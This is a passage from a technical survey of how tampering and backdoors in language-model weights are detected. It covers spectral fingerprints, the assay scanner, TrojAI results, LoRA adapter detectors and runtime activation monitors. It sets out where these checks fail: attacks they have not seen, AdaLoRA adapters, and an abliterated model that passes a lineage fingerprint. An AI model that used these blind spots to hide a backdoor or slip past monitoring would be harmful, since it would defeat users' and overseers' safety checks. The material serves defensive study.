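| Strength of the edit θ, which is also the spectral norm of ΔW | Spectral norm of the copy | Frobenius norm of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.56 | 81.92 |
| 0.64 | 2.56 | 81.92 |
| 1.28 | 2.56 | 81.93 |
| 2.00 | 2.82 | 81.94 |
| 2.56 | 3.20 | 81.96 |
| 5.00 | 5.33 | 82.07 |

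An edit at the threshold is not weak for the inputs it affects. This random matrix gives a typical input of length 1 an output of length 1.28. If the input lies along the edit's direction, the edit adds another output of length 1.28, nearly perpendicular to the original one. The combined length is √(1.28² + 1.28²) ≈ 1.81, which is still well below 2.56, even though half of the squared output now comes from the edit. (The exact threshold also takes account of inputs that combine the edit's direction with the directions the matrix already stretches most.)

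The theorem describes a limit, so the spectral norm of a matrix of finite width will still shift slightly. For an edit of strength 0.64, a rough estimate of the shift at this width is a few ten-thousandths. Requiring exact agreement would detect this shift, but a hash check would be better for that. A tolerance that accepts ordinary rounding could easily accept the shift too.

Storing the other singular values adds surprisingly little. A rank-one edit can't move a singular value past its neighbours in the baseline:

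σₖ₊₁(W₀) ≤ σₖ(W) ≤ σₖ₋₁(W₀)

With 4,096 singular values between 0 and 2.56, adjacent values are about 0.0006 apart on average. Only the largest value can move far, because it has no neighbour above it.

The same edit is obvious in the difference matrix. The random matrix cancels in the subtraction, leaving one non-zero singular value, equal to θ, and a stable rank of 1. At the threshold, the relative weight change is 1.28/81.92, or 1.6 per cent. Rounding can add noise to ΔW, and *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) recommends comparing rank statistics with what noise alone would produce.

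### How trained weights differ from random ones

Training gives a matrix some singular values far above the random range. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found such outliers in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. Query matrices, which help determine how strongly a model relates one word to another, departed furthest from the random pattern, while attention-output matrices stayed close to it. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) shows roughly 10 to 30 outliers in GPT-2's table of word representations, above a bulk of values that closely follows the random prediction.

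Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, report far more singular values beyond their estimate of the random edge in LLaMA-2-7B, whose query matrices have the same dimensions as the random example. Each query matrix has an average of 1,519 such values, which make up 87.8 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm.

That count is probably too high. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise from the median squared singular value, using a formula that gives only about a third of the true variance for a purely random square matrix. If they then apply the standard formula for the edge, almost a third of such a matrix's singular values (about 1,290 out of 4,096) would count as outliers. Their average for LLaMA-2-7B's attention-output matrices is 1,393, not much higher, which fits the finding by Staats and colleagues that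 these matrices stay near random. Dewage and colleagues call the threshold approximate and note that the values below it also contain learned structure.

Even a few outliers make the spectral norm less sensitive to an unrelated edit. Suppose training has raised the largest singular value of our matrix from 2.56 to 10. An independent edit of strength 5 would produce a new singular value of about 5.3, far outside the random bulk, but the spectral norm would stay at about 10. A stored list of all the singular values might reveal the new one, unless training had already produced others near 5.3.

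An edit can also change the spectral norm more than the independence assumption predicts. If it lies exactly along the direction that the baseline already stretches most, its full strength is added to the norm. An edit of only 0.1 would then raise the norm from 2.56 to 2.66, the most that Weyl's inequality allows. Training calculates each update from the current weights, so there is no reason to expect its edits to be independent of them. The threshold of 1.28 is therefore a guide to how much a stored norm can miss, and shouldn't be used as the detection limit for a real model.

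### Three runs of assay

mlab-sh's *assay* is a small open-source scanner for model files that can work with or without a baseline. When it has one, it reads matching pairs of tensors together, so the computer never needs to hold two complete models in memory. The documentation includes three runs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. They are demonstrations by the tool's own developer and give no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

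To find layers that stand out from the others, *assay* computes a statistic for each layer. If there is a baseline, the statistic is the layer's relative change from it. Otherwise, it is a property of the layer itself, such as its total size. *assay* then takes the median of the statistic across the layers and measures how far each layer is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). By default, *assay* flags any layer that is at least 5 MADs from the median.

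| Run | Layer figures | Largest relative change in one tensor | Flagged layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without a baseline | Size from 787 to 841 | Not applicable | 3 and 11 |
| GPT-2 against a copy with one tensor multiplied by 4 | Change of 0.536 in layer 5 and zero elsewhere | 0.75 | 5 |
| GPT-2 against DialoGPT | Change from 0.14 to 0.21 | 1.46 | None |

The first run used the ordinary GPT-2, so its two flags are presumably false alarms. Layer 11, the last layer, was 7.3 MADs from the median in size, although the largest layer was only 7 per cent bigger than the smallest. Layer 3 was 6.0 MADs away in average kurtosis. Unmodified layers differ from one another, and without a baseline the tool can't distinguish those differences from tampering. When mlab-sh compared GPT-2 with the altered copy, it didn't flag layers 3 and 11 because neither had changed.

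In the altered copy, mlab-sh had multiplied one tensor in layer 5 by 4. With the original in the denominator, as in *Reuse or Relearn?*, the relative change should be

‖4W₀ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖ = 3

*assay* reports 0.75. The command expects the suspect model first and the baseline second, but the demonstration puts the original GPT-2 first and the altered copy second. The altered tensor therefore became the denominator:

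‖W₀ − 4W₀‖ / ‖4W₀‖ = 3/4

This order compresses large increases. Multiplying the tensor by 100 would give 0.99, and no increase could reach 1. The figure for layer 5 as a whole was lower, at 0.536, because the layer's other tensors hadn't changed.

The reported score for layer 5, 12.0 MADs, also needs some care. Eleven of the twelve layers had a change of zero, so the median and the MAD were both zero, and a score can't be calculated by dividing by zero. The documentation doesn't explain how *assay* handles this, but using the mean absolute deviation instead would give exactly 12, since 0.536 / (0.536/12) = 12. If so, the score would show only that the change was concentrated in one layer, because any single altered layer in a 12-layer model would score 12 regardless of the size of the change.

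Either design would have handled this case easily. Both norms grow in proportion to the weights, so a stored summary containing either one would have been enough to detect the change.

DialoGPT is a harder comparison because it is a full fine-tune of GPT-2, and every layer changed. One tensor had a relative change of 1.46, almost twice that of the deliberately scaled tensor. A simple limit on the change in any one tensor would flag this legitimate fine-tune before it flagged the tampering. The order of the models may partly explain this, since DialoGPT was again the denominator. With GPT-2 as the denominator, the 1.46 would become something between 0.59 and 3.17, depending on the tensor's original size, compared with 3 for the scaled tensor. The output doesn't show which tensor this was, but it must either lie outside the twelve layers or be too small to affect its layer's total much.

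*assay* didn't flag DialoGPT because its rule depends on differences between layers:

score of a layer = (change in the layer − median change) / MAD

If every layer changes by the same fraction, each one is at the median and none stands out. Multiplying all the changes by ten wouldn't alter any score, because the formula's numerator and denominator would both grow tenfold. So a model whose layers had changed by 1.4 to 2.1, in the same pattern as DialoGPT's, would also pass.

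The mlab-sh rule intentionally ignores changes spread across every layer, so that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't raise alarms. But harmful training can also spread across every layer, and the rule would miss it. To detect such training, a checker also needs a limit on the overall size of ΔW, based on how much training the developer claims to have done.

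## Fingerprints for tracing a model's origin and fingerprints for detecting tampering

Much of the research on weight fingerprints aims to trace a model's origin, whereas *assay* aims to detect tampering. Some developers fine-tune somebody else's open model and then claim to have trained it from scratch. To prove where such a model came from, the original developer needs statistics that stay almost the same if the copier fine-tunes the model, prunes it or merges its weights with another model's. A user checking for tampering needs statistics that shift measurably after such changes, since fine-tuning is one way to install a backdoor. Researchers call both kinds of statistic fingerprints and often compute both from singular values, so it's easy to mistake evidence that one works for evidence that the other does.

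### GhostSpec

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, trace origins with a method called GhostSpec. It reads the four attention matrices in each layer: the query and key matrices, which relate words to one another, and the value and output matrices, which determine what information passes between them. The comparison has five steps:

1. In each layer, multiply the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, then compute the singular values of both products.
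2. To compare a layer of one model with a layer of the other, keep only the largest singular values. The number to keep is the smaller of the two effective ranks (the rough count of directions that matter).
3. Rescale each list to run from 1 down to 0, take the mean squared difference between the two lists, and average the results for the two products.
4. Do this for every possible pair of layers, then find the cheapest way to match the layers in order. Each skipped layer costs 0.002, which lets the method compare models of different depths.
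5. Convert *d*, the average distance between the matched layers, into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(*d* − 0.00371)))

The products in the first step protect against someone disguising a model by changing the query and key matrices together so that the model computes exactly the same thing, for example by doubling one and halving the other. More complicated changes of this kind alter the singular values of each matrix but cancel in the product. After Wang and colleagues applied such changes to Llama-2-7b-chat, the altered copy scored only 0.2585 when they used the four matrices separately, but 0.9761 when they used the products.

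That 0.9761 is also the highest possible score, because *d* is zero when two models have identical singular values, and the formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^(−3.71)) ≈ 0.9761. Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b, scored 0.9760 against its parent. That score implies a *d* of about 0.000005, so the rescaled singular values typically differed by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llemma, a descendant with far more additional training, still scored 0.9532. Among unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.0000 and OPT-6.7b scored 0.5025, both well below the cut-off of 0.85.

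Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 63 pairs of models and report an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed relatives and false matches) of 0.9867, equivalent to one wrong pair. They chose the cut-off on the same 63 pairs, which inflates the result, but the same cut-off also classified 12 further pairs correctly. Four of those 12 paired Qwen2.5-32B with its descendants, and all four scored 0.9761, so to four decimal places GhostSpec couldn't distinguish these descendants from exact copies of the original.

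The method discards some evidence that could distinguish related models. Its second step removes the small singular values, but Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Staats and colleagues that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values. Its third step removes any change of overall scale. Both steps suit origin tracing because they remove differences that would hide a family relationship.

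GhostSpec has also provided evidence in a real dispute over the origin of the model Pangu-Pro-MoE. The closest matches it found were Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned descendant of that model. Wang and colleagues treat this as a possible connection that needs further evidence.

### SELF and later methods

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses only the query and key matrices of the first eight layers. It multiplies the two matrices in one order to get singular values and in the other order to get eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a square matrix scales a direction that it doesn't turn.) SELF keeps the 256 largest of each, rescales each list to a vector of length 1, and adds up the absolute differences between the lists of the two models being compared. The fingerprint has 4,096 numbers. A distance below 24 means the models are related.

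The fine-tuned models in the main tests had distances between 0.46 and 20.98, and the nearest unrelated model was 34.5 away. One heavily pruned descendant of Llama-2-7B came close to the cut-off, at 23.25. On a separate benchmark of 65 models, SELF identified 97.9 per cent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A false alarm here means mistaking an unrelated model for a relative, not flagging a harmless change.

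The distance is a poor measure of how much a model has been fine-tuned. A finance model trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) was 0.85 from Llama-2-7B, while a mathematics model trained on 1.8 billion tokens was only 0.46 away. Very long training does produce a larger distance. CodeLlama, trained on 500 billion tokens, was 12.66 away.

Zhang and colleagues also measured which parts of the model best separate related models from unrelated ones. They subtracted the distance of the furthest related model from that of the nearest unrelated model, so a negative result means that at least one related model was further away than an unrelated one. The result was 11.3 for the query and key matrices in the first eight layers, −10.3 for the last eight layers, and −8.1 for the value and output matrices of the early layers. They chose the early layers partly because earlier research had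 found that fine-tuning changes them less. A tamper detector would have to include the later layers, because fine-tuning changes those more.

AWM, another lineage fingerprint from 2025, compares attention matrices using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. It also searches for the best pairing of layers. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) ran AWM on 20 pairs that shared a base model and 27 unrelated pairs. The related pairs scored between 0.997 and 1.000, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.0084. The gap is wide, but models of different sizes from the same series scored near zero despite their resemblance. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 0.0020.

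Chen and colleagues propose a simpler statistic called Trace, which does better on such cases. For each of seven types of matrix, they list the Frobenius norms in layer order and correlate the two models' lists. The score is the average of the seven correlations. Pairs with the same base again scored 0.997 or more. Different sizes from one series scored between 0.45 and 0.93, and unrelated models between 0.03 and 0.62. The last two ranges overlap, and the AUROC for distinguishing these two kinds of pair was 0.85.

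The smallest of these fingerprints, described in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has eight numbers. Each number is the average effective rank of the gate matrices in one of eight successive groups of layers. A gate matrix controls how much of each intermediate feature passes through a layer, and its effective rank is computed from its 128 largest singular values. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers. Fine-tuned relatives scored between 0.973 and 1.000, and 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.229.

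Eight points can easily line up by chance, and a larger test suggests that they sometimes do. Using 64 singular values and a cut-off of 0.9, He and colleagues identified 27 of 30 related pairs but also matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones. Correlation is also unaffected by any change that raises all eight numbers by the same amount or percentage. Adding random noise equal to 2 per cent of the gate matrices' Frobenius norm left the score at 1.0000. An edit of the same size aimed at the four dominant directions lowered it to 0.652, so the score depends heavily on where a change falls.

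### What a match confirms

Suppose a user downloads a file labelled Qwen2.5-32B and GhostSpec gives it a score of 0.9761. This is good evidence against the file being a mislabelled Yi-34B, which scored 0.0003. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and three other descendants also scored 0.9761, so the file could be any of them. In terms of probability, evidence changes the odds of tampering by the ratio

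chance of this score if someone altered the copy / chance of this score if nobody did

If the alteration is no larger than the fine-tuning behind those four descendants, the ratio is close to 1, so the user should be about as suspicious of tampering as before.

One of SELF's results makes this more worrying. Zhang and colleagues tested an "abliterated" version of Qwen2.5-7B, edited to stop it refusing harmful requests. It and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were both at a distance of 0.6330 from Qwen2.5-7B. The editor probably started from the Instruct version and changed only matrices that SELF doesn't read. Abliteration usually alters the matrices that write each layer's output and leaves the query and key matrices alone. The match is correct for tracing origins, since the two models belong to the same family. But a user who took it as a sign of safety would be running a model that no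 longer refuses harmful requests.

A lineage fingerprint can still serve as a first check on a file that no hash covers, because it shows whether a quantised or fine-tuned model comes from the family its publisher claims.

### Subspace alignment

*Who Built This Model?* finds a part of the fingerprint that separates models with the same base. The method, called subspace alignment, compares the output directions of two matrices and ignores the amount of stretching along each one. For each matrix, Chen and colleagues take the 256 output directions with the largest singular values. If U₁ and U₂ hold these directions for the two models, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces they span. A cosine of 1 means the subspaces share a direction, and 0 means one subspace contains a direction perpendicular to everything in the other. The score for a layer is the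 average of its three smallest cosines. Chen and colleagues then average the three lowest-scoring layers for each type of matrix, and average those results over the seven types.

| Baseline | Copy | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on 5,200 examples | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Official Instruct version | 0.997 | 0.814 |
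| Qwen2.5-14B | Official Instruct version | 0.998 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B | Official Thinking version | 0.999 | 0.184 |

Fine-tuning on more data lowered the alignment score, as it should, but small differences in the score are less reliable. Adding faint random noise to the weights lowered the score for the model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples by 0.017, more than the 0.014 gap between the models fine-tuned on 26,000 and 52,000 examples.

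The method is so sensitive partly because it keeps only the top 256 directions. For example, suppose the baseline is diag(5, 2.01, 2), the copy is diag(5, 2.01, 2.02), and we keep the top two directions instead of 256. The baseline keeps the first and second axes, but the copy keeps the first and third. The smallest cosine falls from 1 to 0, although the relative weight change is only 0.35 per cent. In a real matrix, the 256th and 257th singular values may be similarly close, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a large change.

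The score also misses some large changes. Reversing every weight's sign leaves the set of output directions the same, so the alignment stays at 1. The method doesn't compare input directions, so it can miss a change that only rearranges which inputs lead to which outputs. It also needs a larger stored summary than the other methods. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 256 directions take up about a million numbers, or one sixteenth of the matrix.

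### Quantisation compared with fine-tuning

To detect tampering in quantised models, a fingerprint must change less under legitimate quantisation than under unwanted fine-tuning. Tests with Qwen2.5-7B as the baseline allow a rough comparison. Higher figures mean greater similarity for every method except SELF, which measures distance. He et al. compared their quantised copies with the Instruct version those copies were made from.

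| Method | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy | Instruct version | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.6330 | 44.9 or more |
| He and colleagues | 0.911 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.229 or less |
| Trace | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.585 or less |
| Subspace alignment | 0.947 | 0.357 | 0.823 | Not applicable |

The method of He and colleagues scores the Instruct version as closer to the original than the quantised copies, so any tolerance that accepts those copies would also accept the Instruct version. Subspace alignment has the same problem with the 4-bit copy. A tolerance could separate the 8-bit copy from the Instruct version, but it might still accept a more lightly fine-tuned model, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 after training on 5,200 examples.

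SELF's figures are the most promising, which is surprising for a method designed to ignore fine-tuning. The quantised copies were more than 150 times closer to the baseline than the Instruct version was. Lowering the cut-off from 24 to, say, 0.1 would accept the quantised copies and flag every fine-tuned model that Zhang and colleagues list. Oddly, the 4-bit and 8-bit copies have exactly the same distance, although 4-bit rounding is much coarser. The two distances also match for Llama-2-7B, at 0.0156. Somebody should repeat these measurements before relying on such a tolerance. Even if the results are confirmed, the check would cover only the query and key matrices in eight layers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the baseline, the abliterated copy would probably still pass.

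## What weight statistics have detected in experiments

To test whether weight statistics can detect tampering, researchers train some models with a backdoor and others without one, then check whether a detector can tell them apart. Much of the early evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2020. (A trojan is another name for a backdoor.) In most rounds, entrants received labelled clean and backdoored models to build a detector with, and a government server then scored the detector on models the entrants hadn't seen.

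### The TrojAI rounds

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that average weight norm did not distinguish backdoored image classifiers from clean ones in round 11. The paper tested this measure because a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, which might give its weight matrices larger norms. It averaged the Frobenius norms of each model's tensors, and the averages for clean and backdoored models overlapped heavily. Using the average as a detector gave an accuracy of 0.5, the same as chance.

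Huster and colleagues then kept each tensor's norm separate and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the labelled models. Its accuracy on held-out models was 0.64. The norms therefore contain some information about the backdoor, but the difference is not simply that backdoored models have larger norms. They say they have no strong explanation for why these features work.

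Their main detector uses individual weights instead of norms. They build one for each architecture:

1. Subtract the reference model (the pre-trained model from which the others were fine-tuned) and divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
2. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate the labelled clean models from the labelled backdoored ones.
3. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 individual weights that separate the two groups best when used alone.
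4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

The table gives the AUROC for six rounds, with and without subtracting the reference.

| Round | Task | Reference subtracted | Not subtracted | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
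| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 11, the average norm did no better than chance, but the linear classifier reached 0.99. The weights contained evidence that averaging the norms had discarded.

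Subtracting the reference helped in rounds 10, 11 and 15, where the models had a common ancestor. It made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, where the organisers trained every model from random weights. Huster and colleagues note that subtraction alone can't make two groups easier to separate with a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount. The gain probably comes from combining subtraction with the scaling in step 1, which then measures each weight's change relative to the other changes in its tensor.

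In round 13, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution, and the AUROC fell to 0.52. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a detector in practice, because a suspicious download may not resemble any labelled collection of models. Only one entrant exceeded 0.8, using trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

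A detector sometimes works on a new trigger, though. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small image classifiers from random weights, using two triggers. When they fitted the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00. They first had to sort the entries of each tensor by size; without sorting, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.63. Models trained from scratch arrange their internal units in an arbitrary order, so the 500th weight in one doesn't correspond to the 500th in another.

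The method also needs many examples, generally about 50 labelled models per architecture. Round 9 provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting classifiers performed poorly. Adding the released test models to the training set raised the average AUROC to 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on two simpler language models. This fits an older conjecture that a backdoor is easier to hide in a model with spare capacity.

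In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also found that model size matters. Weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models with a reference set, but it gets much worse on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later phases with larger models, although it needs far more computation. They also found that a detector built for one field, such as image recognition, often fails in another.

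They also found that ordinary training can produce "natural" trojans, in which a model learns a false shortcut that an attacker may be able to exploit, such as always associating cows with grass. A model labelled clean may therefore still have a working trigger, even though nobody deliberately planted a backdoor.

### Spectral statistics of LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters avoid part of the size problem. An adapter's update is already the difference matrix for the layer it modifies, so the analysis excludes the billions of unchanged weights from the start.

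Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues published the first version of their backdoor detector in February 2026, in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. They made 400 clean adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, using eight kinds of training data, and 100 backdoored adapters, with the trigger in 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the training examples. For each adapter, they added the updates to the four attention projections in layer 21 and computed five statistics of the sum: the spectral norm, Frobenius norm, concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis of the entries. They scaled each statistic using its mean and spread among clean adapters, then combined the five with a logistic regression.

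On the test set, this detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones, an accuracy of 97 per cent. (The abstract claims "less than 2% false positives", but one in 50 is exactly 2 per cent.) The paper's worked example is unreliable because its numbers are inconsistent. With a spectral norm of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, the adapter's singular values must add up to 8.5/0.92, or about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum, but the example lists it as 12.3.

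The later version uses 20 numbers per adapter, keeps the four projections separate, and adds models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of the three families and reported no errors. With only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

They also measured how well each statistic worked alone, averaging over the four projections. The spectral and Frobenius norms were the weakest, with AUROCs of about 0.57 to 0.65. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis did better, but the best single statistic differed between families. Even the low figures for the norms slightly overstate how well they work. A statistic counted as useful whether backdoored adapters scored higher or lower on it, so its AUROC couldn't fall below 0.5, and the figures come from the calibration adapters,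 not the test set.

The choice of layer had a large effect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined four measures of separability between the two groups into a score from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank made less difference. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. The first version had warned that a backdoor might blend into the noise at rank 32, but these results give little support for that.

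The later version distinguishes "the finetuned layer" from "non-finetuned layers", which suggests that each adapter changed only one layer. The results may therefore not extend to the many public adapters that change every layer, because the clearest trace of a backdoor in such an adapter may not be in the layer that the detector examines.

The study also shows that detecting a backdoor doesn't always reveal what it does. In many of the backdoored adapters, the trigger made the model output a word such as "HACKED". The researchers listed the 20 tokens that the dominant singular direction of the output projection promoted most. When 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, the first fragment of the planted word appeared at position 4.75 on average. At 1 per cent, the average was 20.35, where 21 means that the word was absent, so inspecting that direction would usually have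 revealed nothing about what these weaker backdoors did.

### When the norm worked

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) at first seems to contradict the finding that norms are weak. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise malicious prompts, and gave some a backdoor that made them label malicious prompts as harmless. For each adapter, he took the Frobenius norm of the update to each matrix, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and computed the standard deviation of these norms. The standard deviation perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones (AUROC 1.000 on 34 adapters).

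The statistic worked much less well on other models. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, its AUROC fell to 0.65, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed used in training affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the same statistic scored 0.56. The average norm scored 1.000, but Lelle had only six Llama adapters. With six adapters, a useless statistic has at least a one in 20 chance of ordering them perfectly, whatever the split between clean and backdoored, and Lelle tried several statistics.

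The cut-off also depended on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 cut-off to the small Qwen model's adapters of other ranks, it missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The checker can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a separate cut-off for each rank, but somebody has to train clean adapters at every rank to set them.

The two studies probably disagree because their clean adapters varied by different amounts. Lelle's were all trained on the same task with the same settings, so even a small change in the norms stood out. The clean adapters in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma study were trained on many tasks, which can change the norms even without a backdoor. Lelle also measured the MLP (feed-forward) matrices, where he found the strongest signs of the backdoor, while the other study measured only attention. A user who downloads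 adapters from strangers is closer to the situation in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma study, because those adapters will have been trained on many different tasks.

### Testing on other people's backdoors

Designers usually test a detector on backdoors they made themselves. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a library of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that lets them test on backdoors made by others. The paper also introduced a detector, itself called PEFTGuard, that feeds the full query and value updates from every layer into a convolutional neural network, a type of network often used for images.

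Pitzalis and colleagues used PADBench to compare PEFTGuard, their own detector Z-PEFT, which uses 16 descriptors per attention head, and the LoRA detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know how each detector handles a type of attack it hasn't seen before. For adapters trained on AG News, a collection of news articles, PADBench has four types of attack: InsertSent uses a fixed sentence as the trigger, RIPPLE uses rare words, Syntactic uses a sentence structure, and StyleBkd uses a writing style. In the test below, they trained each detector on three of the attacks and measured the AUROC on the fourth.

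| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | LoRA detector, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLE | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

PEFTGuard's figures may be too low because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, before it had completed three passes through the data. Training Z-PEFT took about half an hour.

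The LoRA detector did no better than guessing. It also performed poorly when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a single attack, with AUROCs of about 0.37 to 0.64. Training and testing on the same attack gave only 0.45 for RIPPLE, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd, so the problem wasn't simply a failure to generalise. The choice of training attack made little difference. For RIPPLE adapters, for example, the AUROC was between 0.443 and 0.452 whether the detector was trained on RIPPLE, Syntactic or StyleBkd.

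However, this test didn't use the detector that made no errors. Pitzalis and colleagues describe a method that combines the attention updates of layer 21 into five statistics, as the first version does, and they cite the paper under its original title. Even that version ran on half its usual input, because PADBench contains only the query and value updates and the method normally also uses the key and output updates. PADBench can supply only ten of the 20 numbers that the later version uses.

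The adapters also differed. PADBench's AG News adapters were for Llama-2-7B and apparently had a rank of 256, compared with 16 in the original study. If the original adapters changed only layer 21, that difference in layers could matter more than any other. The retest is good evidence that five statistics from one layer aren't a general backdoor detector. Neither the retest nor the designers' perfect scores show whether the 20-number version would work on other people's adapters.

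### Where Z-PEFT fails

In Z-PEFT's own experiments, the detector was less reliable on attacks it had not seen in training. When the test adapters came from attacks and configurations it had seen, its overall AUROC was 0.9986. When it was trained on one AG News attack and tested on another, its AUROC averaged 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard, but fell to 0.601 when it was trained on Syntactic and tested on RIPPLE.

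Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a broad mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter types, leaving out one configuration at a time. Its AUROC was just 0.635 on an attack called Alpaca, even though the training set included another attack, Hard, on the same dataset. A more varied training set can also make a detector worse. Z-PEFT scored 0.9999 on rank-256 Hard adapters when it trained only on Hard adapters of other ranks, but 0.887 when it trained on the broad mixture.

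The worst result came from AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others. With AdaLoRA left out of training, the AUROC was 0.263, so in about 74 per cent of pairs the clean adapter scored as more suspicious than the backdoored one. Reversing the scores would have given 0.737, but a user couldn't know to do that without labelled AdaLoRA adapters. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out each of the other four adapter types in turn, the AUROC was above 0.99 every time.

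In each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, Z-PEFT takes 512 descriptors each from the query update, the value update and their sum. That makes 32 × 3 × 512 = 49,152 numbers per adapter, while the AG News experiment had only 850 training adapters. A linear classifier with so many more inputs than examples can fit almost any set of labels, so only its results on unseen adapters count as evidence. The accuracy figures are also optimistic, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the cut-off using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real user wouldn't know.

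Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two ranks influenced the classifier more than the norms and the individual singular values did. This agrees with the single-statistic results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters. In both studies, a backdoor changed the shape of the update more reliably than its size.

### Monitoring the directions that changed

All the detectors above classify a model before anyone uses it. *Watch the Weights* instead uses the difference matrix to decide what to monitor while the model runs. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from two matrices, the attention output and the MLP down-projection, which both write directly to the model's internal state. They keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each difference matrix, or 40 per layer.

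They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the cosine of the angle between its activations (the numbers that represent its internal state) and each direction, which measures how closely the two align. The lowest and highest cosines for each direction define its normal range. Later, the monitor flags an input if any of its tokens falls outside the range for any direction. This requires only the base model and normal traffic, with no backdoored examples.

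The backdoored models tested refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The table shows how often the monitor flagged inputs containing the trigger, along with its false-alarm rate, which here is the share of ordinary conversations it flagged, not the share of harmless models.

| How the backdoor was trained | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
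|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Three types (badnet, ctba, sleeper) | 100% | 100% | 0.36–0.42% |
| LoRA | Virtual prompt injection (vpi) | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Several alternative triggers (mtba) | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two types (badnet, ctba) | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several alternative triggers (mtba) | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
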